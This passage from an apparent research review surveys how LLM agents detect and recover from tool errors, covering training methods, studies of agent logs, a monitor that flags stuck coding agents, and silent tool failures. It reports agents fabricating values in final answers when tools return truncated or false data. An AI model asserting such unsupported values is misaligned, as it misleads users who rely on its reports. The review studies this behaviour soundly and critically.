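| Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% | 19.5% |

The test errors came from the same four kinds of damage as the training errors, and some follow a recognizable template. For instance, wrong-order errors use a call with no arguments. Even so, no model repaired more than 15% of them on its first attempt. Training raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.5 points on BFCL v3, whose tasks did not come from this procedure.

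Su and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement learning algorithms on the same data, but every version received the lessons, so this comparison can't show what the lessons added. A comparison using Llama is more useful for judging how to teach the lessons, and there reinforcement learning made better use of them than imitation did. With five attempts, Llama's repair rate rose from 6.8% to 12.6% with a prompt asking for a diagnosis, to 16.9% with supervised training on the examples, and to 26.4% with reinforcement learning.

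### Remedies from a list

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used only supervised training. They cut off ToolBench trajectories at the first failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, guided by a dictionary of more than 55 errors and their remedies. They then fine-tuned four models on about 50,000 trajectories, 80% of which contained failures. When the agent hits an error at run time, a program also finds the most similar error in the dictionary and gives the agent the remedy listed for it.

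The best-known result is for Gemma-3-12B, whose recovery rate (the share of failures from which it recovered, as judged by GPT-5) rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. The abstract also gives the higher figure as 89.86%, apparently by swapping two digits. In the table below, the agent with a critic did not receive PALADIN's training. After each error, the critic helped it choose from a prepared list of remedies.

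| Model | Original model | With critic and list | PALADIN training, no lookup | PALADIN training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 (32B) | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Every model recovered more often with the critic and list than with PALADIN's training but no lookup. Training still helped considerably, but the highest scores depended on a program that supplied the right remedy.

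The test also closely resembled the training. Its errors came from the same seven categories, and GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training recoveries and graded the results against a list of expected responses. A model trained to imitate GPT-5's remedies would have an advantage under this grading. Vuddanti and colleagues ran another test with errors missing from the dictionary, but the recovery rates they report match those in the main test to one decimal place. They may be the same results, so they are weak evidence that the skill generalizes.

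PALADIN shows that models can learn recovery from examples. Because none of its baselines used reinforcement learning, it can't show whether models still need those examples when they also train on outcomes.

### Outcome training with and without lessons

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Agent-Reflex*. They collected 24,510 real tool errors from agents' runs on nine benchmarks, sorted them into eight types and injected them into simulated tools. Nine models attempted the same tasks, and another model wrote recovery rules for each environment by comparing the successes with the failures.

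Dong and colleagues first had Qwen3-8B generate recoveries with these rules in its prompt. They then removed the rules and trained the model on the recoveries that worked. Next, they used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and occasional tool errors. During this stage, the model also rescored its own actions with the rules in context, and training favored the actions that the rules made more probable. This second signal gives the model feedback on individual decisions.

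AgentNoiseBench adds tool errors and confusing user behavior to two existing benchmarks. The full method scored 45.9% on its tasks from τ²-Bench (also called TAU2-Bench) and 12.3% on its tasks from VitaBench. Without the rule-based signal, the method scored 43.7% and 9.5%. The lessons therefore added 2.2 and 2.8 percentage points to outcome training with tool errors.

Both versions had already received supervised recovery lessons. Leaving out the lessons that started from an error state lowered performance more, by 4.6 and 3.4 points. In a separate comparison, all models started from the original Qwen3-8B and trained for 100 steps on the same tasks. The method with rules outperformed both plain GRPO and outcome training with injected errors.

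This is the best evidence so far that explicit lessons add something to outcome rewards. But 100 steps is a short run, and longer training on outcome rewards alone might have caught up. The scores also measure success on whole tasks, so the lessons may have improved other skills besides recovery.

Adding tool errors to training seems to do little on its own. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made random tool calls fail while training a 3-billion-parameter agent, without changing the reward. Low failure rates barely affected final success. At a 10% failure rate, learning slowed because fewer attempts succeeded and earned a useful reward. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gives partial credit for a related reason. Without it, 38% of its training tasks produced no differences in reward.

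Outcome rewards can, however, teach some error diagnosis. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final judgment of a solution became 2.5 to 5.4 points better at finding the first error in agents' trajectories. The gains were larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually requires checking each step. Agents can also fail by leaving something out, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

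Rewarding individual steps has not proved a reliable alternative. Zhu and colleagues found that it helped on FrozenLake, but the benefit largely disappeared on more realistic tasks.

### How much larger models already recover

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* reports recovery rates on BFCL v4 of more than 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 20% for the original Qwen3-8B. The 5.7 points gained from explicit practice are less than a fifth of that gap, although plain GRPO may have already closed some of it.

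Dong and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison under tool errors. The last column of the table shows each model's τ²-Bench score with tool errors divided by its score without them.

| Model | Without errors | With tool errors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.1% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B with Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 38.4% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 37.0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 61.0% | 75% |
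| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 57.0% | 78% |

Agent-Reflex raised the share of the error-free score kept under tool errors by 8 points, closing about a third of the gap to the two best models. Most of its improvement under tool errors therefore came from doing the tasks better in general. The comparison is approximate because the error-free scores of the three commercial models come from a separate report. These models also differ from Qwen3-8B in both size and training, and their training may have included error recovery.

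The benefit of teaching recovery doesn't clearly shrink as models grow. In PALADIN, training without the lookup raised the recovery rate by 27 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Both models still had plenty of room to improve, but the leading commercial models may have less room on simple errors.

Those models have much more to gain on errors that stay hidden. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected real failures from six agents operating desktop computers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the errors were bad decisions, such as using records from the wrong year, and a typical one became evident only 17 steps later. Agents had to continue each task from a point up to 25 steps after the mistake, without being told about it. At best, they noticed 44.0% of the errors and completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least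 one of three attempts.

The test is hard partly because its situations were taken from runs that had already failed. But models that did well on ordinary tasks did not always recover well from errors. Starting fresh, Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the tasks in one desktop benchmark, yet it detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. *ParaRecover* (2026) likewise found that leading models with high completion rates were poor at locating hidden failures when several tool calls ran in parallel.

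Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries from these hidden errors. Its average awareness of errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its average partial-completion score rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. When the fine-tuned model took over soon after the mistake, it recovered from Kimi-K3's failures better than Kimi-K3 did, even though Kimi-K3 was far stronger on ordinary tasks. The training used only supervised examples, so it is still unclear whether outcome rewards alone could have done the same.

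## What do agent logs show about errors and retries?

Logs of coding agents show that failed runs contain more repeated actions than successful ones. The number of errors in a run and how quickly the agent gets past them predict success much less reliably. In the largest study, both measures correlated positively with success for some agents and negatively for others.

Agent logs record the mistakes that agents make on their own and everything they do afterwards, whereas most experiments in the previous sections planted errors or replayed them from a fixed point. Most available logs come from software repair, in which an agent reads a bug report, changes the code and submits a patch. Tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue. The tasks usually come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub.

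### Repeated actions and ignored results

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled 120 trajectories by hand, 40 from each of three repair agents. RepairAgent, which ran on GPT-3.5, worked on Java bugs, while AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on issues from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300. About ten of each agent's trajectories succeeded. They started without fixed labels and labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring thoughts, actions and results by how the two items related to each other.

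An action counted as a repetition if the agent had already taken it with the same parameters, as when it reran a test without changing the code. Results that had little or no effect on the next action were also marked.

| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Ignored results, successful runs | Ignored results, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
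| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 27.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |

Both were more common in failed runs for all three agents. Misreading a result was rare and didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. RepairAgent misread 4.0% of results in successful runs and 3.3% in failed ones. These agents therefore seem to have had more trouble acting on results than understanding them. But the sample is small, and AutoCodeRover's 0% misreading rate in successful runs is based on about 40 pairs of actions because those runs were so short.

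In one run, RepairAgent had a plausible fix by its fifth step but submitted an empty fix while trying to improve the plausible one. It then wrote that the earlier fixes had not worked, and the run continued to step 38.

Agents rarely write at length about their own failures. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label passages in 100 runs from each of three agents. Passages in which the agent examined its own process, including its failures, made up 3.7% of the total for SWE-agent and 4.7% for HyperAgent, which both repair software, and 0.8% for AG2, which was solving math problems. Like other counts of self-critical wording, these shares don't measure recovery from errors.

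### Failed edits and search loops

Hand labelling is too slow for thousands of runs. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted trajectories into graphs automatically with a method called Graphectory. Each distinct action (a command with its arguments) becomes a point in the graph, and arrows connect the actions in the order the agent took them, so repeating an action creates a loop. They applied this method to 4,000 trajectories from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each running four models on all 500 tasks.

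They then inspected 15% of the graphs by hand, half from resolved issues and half from unresolved ones, and defined nine anti-patterns, or recurring signs of wasted effort. Four concern the search for the bug, such as reopening a file the agent has already read. The other five concern edits:

| Anti-pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| UnresolvedRetry | Makes several failed edits to one file in a row, with no later success |
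| EditReversion | Undoes an edit that had succeeded |
| StrNotFound | Tries to replace text that isn't in the file |
| NoEffectEdit | Replaces text with identical text |
| AmbiguousTarget | Tries to replace text that occurs in several places |

StrNotFound and AmbiguousTarget errors are visible to the agent, which can often repair them by rereading the file and copying the right passage. UnresolvedRetry describes an agent that retries without fixing the error. In the most extreme example, SWE-agent with Devstral-small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, tried to edit the same file 183 times and stopped only when it reached the cost limit.

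In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in newer agents. They collected 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified from Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source scaffold OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. A program found each pattern using a fixed rule, so no human or language model had to judge the runs.

| Pattern | Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
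|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test between them | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-read churn | Three reads of one file within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Tool oscillation | At least two cycles of reading, editing and rereading a file, where the edit fails or the agent later overwrites it | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Redundant search | The same search twice within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |

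Tool oscillation, the closest of these to repeated failed edits, appeared in only 6% of runs. Bouzenia and Pradel counted pairs of actions, while Shu and colleagues counted runs, so the results don't show whether newer agents get stuck on edits less often than RepairAgent did. Shu and colleagues' rule would also miss an agent that sent the same failing edit many times without rereading the file.

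None of the patterns is a reliable sign of failure, since search loops appeared in two fifths of the successful runs. Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, but this time tool oscillation and redundant searches were more common in successful ones.

### The effect of task difficulty

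Failed runs may contain more of these patterns simply because they include more hard tasks. On a hard task, even a capable agent has to read more files and make more attempts.

Shu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. They grouped tasks by how long a person would need to fix the issue:

| Time a person needs | Runs that failed | Runs with a search loop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 15% | 34.2% |
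| 15 to 60 minutes | 31% | 49.5% |
| Over an hour | 60% | 67.6% |

Task difficulty accounts for about two fifths of the 15-point gap in search loops that Shu and colleagues observed between failed and resolved runs. If every run had the average chance of a search loop for its difficulty level, loops would appear in 49.8% of failed runs and 43.5% of resolved ones, a gap of 6.3 points. Difficulty also accounts for about half of the gap in re-read churn and about half of the gap in tool oscillation, by the same calculation. A measure of difficulty with more than three levels might account for more.

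Comparing runs on the same task removes much of this problem. Shu and colleagues aligned each failed run with a successful run on the same issue and rated how far the two diverged in three respects. "File selection" covers which files the agent read and changed. "Edit stability" covers repeated failed actions and edits the agent soon overwrote. "Completion behavior" covers dead ends the agent never resolved and steps in an inefficient order.

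Two runs can diverge even when both succeed, so the ratings for failed runs need a baseline. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the runs diverged, both for failed runs and for a broader comparison of the same pairs of scaffolds that wasn't limited to failed runs.

| | Opus 4.6, failed runs | Opus 4.6, broader comparison | GPT-5.4, failed runs | GPT-5.4, broader comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
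| File selection | 38.5% | 18.6% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Edit stability | 15.4% | 13.2% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| Completion behavior | 38.5% | 13.6% | 57.4% | 47.0% |

Failed runs differed little from successful ones in edit stability, especially for Opus 4.6, but differed more clearly in completion behavior. This suggests that these agents failed more often by leaving a problem unresolved than by repeating a bad action. The comparisons included only 52 failed runs for Opus 4.6 and 101 for GPT-5.4. The edit-stability rating also changed in 22% of cases when the researchers used a different successful run.

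### Error rates and quick recoveries

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rules a developer might expect to hold, such as that an agent does better when it makes fewer errors and gets past them quickly. It used 64,380 SWE-bench Verified runs, mostly from public leaderboard submissions, across 126 configurations that each paired one of 43 scaffolds with a model. A program searched the tools' responses for 15 kinds of error, including failed tests, syntax errors and timeouts.

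Ma and colleagues compared resolved with unresolved runs separately within each configuration. For measures such as the error rate, they used the rank-biserial correlation

*r* = 1 − 2*U* / (*n*₁*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of resolved and unresolved runs. *U* is the number of pairs, one run from each group, in which the resolved run has the higher value, with ties counting as half. If *r* is positive, lower values go with success. For the number of turns, the average *r* was 0.32, which means that the resolved run was the shorter one in about 66% of pairs.

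The table shows how many configurations pointed in each direction. The remaining ones showed no measurable effect or had too little data.

| Measure | Less of it goes with success | More of it goes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns that produce an error | 47 | 48 |
| First series of errors ends within two turns | 54 | 44 |
| Share of errors followed by another within three turns | 76 | 13 |
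| Share of actions that repeat an earlier one exactly | 86 | 15 |
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |

Neither error rate nor quick recovery was useful as a general predictor of success. An even split between configurations could arise by chance if a measure had no real connection with success in any of them. But at least some of the disagreement is probably real, because Ma and colleagues estimate that 69% of the variation between configurations in the effect of error rate, and 59% in the effect of quick recovery, is not due to sampling noise.

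Ma and colleagues suggest that the meaning of an error depends on how the agent works. In a scaffold that alternates quickly between editing and testing, many errors may reflect persistent repair. In a scaffold that explores at length, they may show that the agent is lost. Ma and colleagues did not test this interpretation directly.

The definition of an error may also contribute. A careful agent often writes a test that reproduces the bug before trying to fix it. The program counts that test's failure as an error, even though the test is supposed to fail. A series of errors ends at the first response without an error message, so an agent that stops testing and opens a file counts as recovered even if the bug is still there.

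The same ambiguity arises outside software repair. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks involving 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops. In one task, the agent has to run students' Python homework and give a zero to any file that produces an error. The agent needs those error messages to grade the work, so retrying would be a mistake.

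Li and colleagues report that every model they tested had major difficulty keeping track of tool-call errors. The best one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Their scaffold already included error handling for tools, so runs stopped by unhandled errors probably don't fully explain the difficulty.

### Different meanings of backtracking

In Ma and colleagues' study, a lower "backtrack rate" was associated with success in 102 configurations and with failure in only 8. They call backtrack rate the strongest warning sign that works across scaffolds. This result is consistent with backtracking harming agents but does not establish that it does.

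However, their measure of backtracking detects repetitive sequences of actions, whether or not the agent has returned to an earlier decision. They label each turn with its type of action, whether the previous turn produced an error, and whether it falls in the early, middle or late part of the run. They count a backtrack when two consecutive labels match the two just before them. An agent can therefore be counted as backtracking when it edits, tests, edits and tests again, or when it reads four different files in a row.

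Liu and colleagues' definition of backtracking is closer to the ordinary meaning. They divide a repair into finding the bug, patching it and validating the patch, and they call a return to an earlier phase, such as from validation to patching, a "strategic backtrack". If the last action before the return failed, they attribute the backtrack to poor reasoning or tool use. Otherwise they treat it as a normal part of solving the problem.

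In one example from Liu and colleagues, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 changed some code, reviewed it and reran a script that reproduced the bug. The bug was still there, so the agent went back to patching and eventually resolved the issue. They class this as inefficient because a better first edit would have made the extra patching unnecessary, but the agent also successfully recovered from a mistake.

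Unresolved runs contained more backtracks of every kind. We would expect this even if backtracking helps, because an agent has no reason to backtrack when its first patch works. To judge whether backtracking helps, one would have to look only at runs with a failed patch and compare those that backtracked with those that didn't.

### Separating the model, the scaffold and the training

Long runs show how hard it is to compare models using logs. In Ma and colleagues' study, shorter runs succeeded more often within nearly every configuration. But across 33 models in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, weak models tended to stop early, while strong ones often continued for more than 40 turns. A long run can therefore be a sign of a strong model, even though it can also mean that the model is struggling compared with its other runs.

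Liu and colleagues found that the size of the graph and the number of loops generally distinguished resolved from unresolved runs for three of their models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4. That model kept running tests even after it had a working patch, so its successful runs were long too.

A scaffold's stopping rule also affects the figures. RepairAgent continues until it finds a fix or reaches its 40-step limit. Its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful runs averaged 22, but this rule would make failed runs longer regardless of how the model responded to errors.

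Shu and colleagues ran two of their models in two scaffolds each, which better separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. The table shows the median share of actions that failed.

| Model | In its maker's scaffold | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| GLM-5 | not tested | 8.3% |

GPT-5.4 had more than twice the share of failed actions in OpenCode as in Codex, and its success rate was lower (64.2% versus 78.4%). The three models also differed within OpenCode, so both the model and the scaffold evidently matter, although some of the difference may come from how each scaffold records failures. The median rate of successful tool calls in OpenCode was 100% for all three models, so this separate measure of the same runs didn't reflect the failures.

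None of these studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The closest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-V3 and a related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in the same scaffolds. But many of R1's runs ended early because it did not write its responses in the required format, so the two models' logs are poor evidence of how they recover from errors.

The errors in a better model's logs tend to be harder to repair, partly because the model gets further into difficult tasks. Even a clean comparison of logs would have this selection problem, which Zhu and colleagues avoided by placing both models in the same error states.

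Intervening while the agent works gives stronger evidence about causes. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that updates the graph after every step. If it detects a long loop, a failed action or a departure from the plan, it sends the model a message such as "You may be stuck in localization." It can also block an action, such as submitting an untested patch.

They tried the monitor on 86 cases in which SWE-agent had shown problems in several earlier runs. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the rate of resolved issues rose by 11.9% on average. The monitor prompted the agent to avoid the same patterns that the researchers then counted, which makes the 94.1% less impressive. The resolution rate doesn't depend on those patterns, and its rise suggests that some agents could solve more issues if they received an external signal that they were stuck. Part of this gain may have come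 from making the agent test its patches rather than from error recovery.

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller test in which SWE-agent had to search for the bug again after an error. It resolved 3 of 14 tasks with this rule and 2 without it, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

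## Do agents notice and diagnose a failing tool?

Agents usually notice a failure when the tool returns an error message, but they often accept a wrong result that looks normal. Telling an agent what went wrong helps much more than giving it extra attempts, although the main experiment on this may overstate how much of the difficulty lies in diagnosis. Outcome training may contribute to agents' trust in tools, because tools in training environments seldom return false results.

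### Error messages and false values

Kraishan planted faults in 24 multi-step BFCL tasks, which involve file systems, trading, travel booking and other simulated services. Six models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a silently altered value. Each fault fired once, usually early in the run (at a median of step 3, in tasks whose reference solutions took a median of seven calls). A second set of runs with a different prompt brought the total to 1,920 trials. The analysis leaves out 226 trials in which the planned fault never fired, for example because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

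A language model then read one call from each trial, the call's result and what the agent wrote next. It judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its judgment matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both rated.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| An altered value (silent failure) | 58.8% |
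| An error message (loud failure) | 91.3% |

Agents noticed the three faults that produced an error message at almost the same rate, even though each requires a different response. They seem to have reacted to the error message more than to the nature of the fault. Timing doesn't explain the difference in how often agents noticed timeouts and altered values, because both typically occurred at the same step.

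The first row matters because agents sometimes report a problem when the tool has worked. If they would have objected to 26.8% of the altered results anyway, they noticed only about 44% of the rest, compared with 88% for loud failures. This rough correction assumes that needless objections are equally common with and without a fault.

### What counts as recovery

Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it left the simulated services in exactly the same state as the same model did in a separate run without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault for tasks the model can't do. But the models' output varies from run to run, so even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A recovery rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the fault caused 40% of the runs to fail.

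| Fault | Same end state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Altered value | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The other three recovery rates were within the normal variation between runs. An agent can repeat a call after a timeout, but retrying cannot restore a missing tool.

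The result for altered values can overstate recovery, because the fault changed what the agent read but not the service itself. An agent that reads a false account balance and reports it to the user still counts as recovered if every account ends up in the right state.

It is also unclear how much noticing a fault helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't, but this comparison is misleading because altered values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from. Within the same type of fault, noticing was associated with higher odds of recovery (an odds ratio of 1.51). After also controlling for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

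### False data in final answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded what the agent told the user, which an end-state score does not measure. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They classified each answer as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. The table shows four of the faults.

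| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word here, since the agent's only mistake was not noticing that rows were missing.

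Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of a tool result's content by changing only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when told the data were unavailable. This is good evidence that plausible content causes many of the wrong answers, although the gap was small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B.

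Repeated failed attempts don't seem to drive agents to make things up. When a fault persisted and agents retried a visibly failing call at least three times, they fabricated in 7.0% of runs and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%. When the data was degraded or malformed, agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 9% of runs.

According to Kraishan, recovery on the ToolMaze benchmark also dropped most under silent failures. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) looked for naturally occurring silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for scientific work. It argues that the tool itself isn't always at fault, because the failure may arise anywhere in the chain connecting the agent to the tool.

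### Asking the agent to check

Telling agents to check their results made little difference in a test by Kraishan. The prompt for two Claude models included an added line asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for one model and 2.5 for the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Detection of silent failures went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning did help in earlier work by Sun and colleagues, but their models only had to judge a single result on request, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem while carrying out a plan.

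Kaynar and colleagues instead told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with most of the drop coming after explicit errors. It rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, on truncated data, where an agent that hasn't noticed the missing data has no reason to report it.

Even an agent that does check needs access to correct data. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small tables to analyze and falsified the tools' output but left the tables intact. For example, a tool might report the right revenue under the wrong store's name. Across three scaffolds running a GPT model, success fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

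They then compared two ways of using a second attempt with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of tasks. Starting from scratch raised this to 100%, while asking the model to verify its first answer raised it to 90%. Human graders later scored 20 of the tasks and found no difference between the two methods, so the automatic scoring had probably underrated verification.

A fresh start worked so well because only the first result was false and the second attempt could read the correct data. In a further test that began from false data, Tao and Yin controlled what the second attempt received. When it received correct data, 48 of 48 fresh starts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer, but none did when the data were false again. An agent that suspects a silent failure therefore needs another source, such as the original rows, because repeating the call may return the same wrong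 value.

### Five hazards with a way out

The ToolBench-X benchmark tests whether agents can solve a task when a tool malfunctions but the answer is still reachable. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools, and describe it in *Beyond Function Calling*. They started with working tools and added one of five hazards to each task, then used programs and human reviewers to check that the task was still solvable. The last column averages their results for twelve models.

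| Hazard | What happens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The value arrives in an unexpected format | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, for instance because a field has a new name | 42% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or conflicting data | 32% |
| Invocation error | The code between agent and tool drops or changes an argument | 26% |

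The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. Models did poorly on execution failures even though these usually produce an explicit error, so noticing a failure is evidently not enough. The table can't show which hazard lowers success rates the most, because each hazard was tested on different tasks. A task that combines several sources may be hard even when every tool works.

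After the first failed call, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of trajectories, depending on the model, and stopped in fewer than 12%. Models that retried often were not consistently better or worse than models that switched tools. The prompt may have encouraged retries, since it told agents to retry a failed tool or use another one. An agent that calls the same tool again may also be trying to fix the problem by changing the arguments. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of cases, but did so with identical arguments in fewer than 2%.

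### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks to find out why agents failed. In one condition, an agent that had failed got ten more rounds. In another, it was also told what was wrong with the tools. A third condition used the original, working tools.

| Condition | Gain in accuracy over the faulty tools |
|---|---|
| Ten more rounds after a failure | 3.5 to 11.5 points |
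| A hint about the fault after a failure | 25.5 to 35.5 points |
| Working tools | About 35 to 50 points |

The last row shows that the hazards caused many of the failures, at least for these five models. At least two of the five, GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were not among the twelve in the main results, so for most of the twelve it is unclear how much the faulty tools lowered their scores. Kimi-K2.6, for example, solved only 21.2% of the tasks, but might have done badly with working tools too.

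The hints recovered roughly 60–80% of the accuracy lost to the faults, and Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. The comparison with extra rounds supports this conclusion, because most of the gain came from the hints rather than the extra attempts.

But the hints may have helped with more than diagnosis. Tian and colleagues describe them as brief explanations of the fault, yet their prompts also allow a hint to list a tool's required arguments or ask for a value in a standard form, which is part of the repair. The prompts also limited agents without a hint to one retry per failed tool. The experiment therefore shows that agents can often finish the task once they have information about the fault, but it probably overstates the share of failures due to diagnosis alone. A cleaner test would use hints that name only the type of hazard and give all agents the same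 retry limit.

The large effect of hints is compatible with the weak link between noticing and recovery in Kraishan's trials. A hint identifies the problem, whereas Kraishan's measure of noticing requires only that the agent treat a result as a problem. An agent can see that a call has failed and still misjudge whether to repeat it, change an argument or use another tool.

### Reasoning models under faults

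Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they act, with ordinary versions from the same families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two Qwen3 models. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +4.5, so there was no clear difference.

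In ToolBench-X, by contrast, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 41.9% of the tasks with thinking and 37.2% without, a gain of 4.7 points. Treating the runs as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 1 to 9 points for the gain.

The two results mostly measure different things. Kraishan compared each model with its own fault-free runs, which controls for its general ability at the task. ToolBench-X scored whether the agent got the right answer, and its full results include no scores from runs with working tools. Thinking may have made Qwen better at the tasks in general without improving how it handles faults.

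The gains were also largest for the two hazards where an agent has to find another way to act, at 7.6 points for invocation errors and 7.1 for execution failures, compared with about 3 for each of the other three hazards. This fits Kraishan's finding that reasoning models change their actions more, but differences between subgroups of one benchmark may be due to chance.

A third experiment complicates the claim that reasoning models notice less. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose by 8.3 points, and on truncated data it rose from 38% to 52%. Written reasoning therefore seems to have helped agents avoid asserting false data, though removing it did not change the share of correct answers.

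Kraishan's way of measuring noticing may explain some of this disagreement. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as missing it. A reasoning model might do this more often, for example by dealing with the problem in its private deliberation and then making a different call. Kaynar and colleagues avoided this problem by grading final answers. Their ordinary agents wrote down some reasoning before each action, so they compared some reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared long deliberation with less.

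These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. The Claude pair is apparently one model with its thinking mode switched on or off, so it tests deliberation at run time. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 differ in their training, but R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the scaffold didn't run them. The Qwen pair showed the clearest drop in noticing, at 16.6 points, but one pair can't establish a general effect of training.

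### Why training may leave trust intact

None of these studies shows why agents trust their tools. One possible explanation is that outcome training with reliable tools gives a model almost no reason to doubt a well-formed result, but this is an inference, not an experimental finding.

Suppose a fraction *q* of the normal-looking results in training are false. If the agent checks a false result, it ends up with the right answer with probability *d*, where it would otherwise have failed. Checking also uses up turns and so lowers the success rate by a small amount *c*. The effect of always checking on the success rate is then

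*q*·*d* − *c*

With reliable tools, no results are false (*q* = 0), so checking can only lower the reward. Even if 2% of results were false and the agent could correct half of them, checking would gain only one percentage point, before subtracting the penalty for checking. But a model causes many loud failures itself by writing faulty calls, so it can practice repairing them even when the tools always work.

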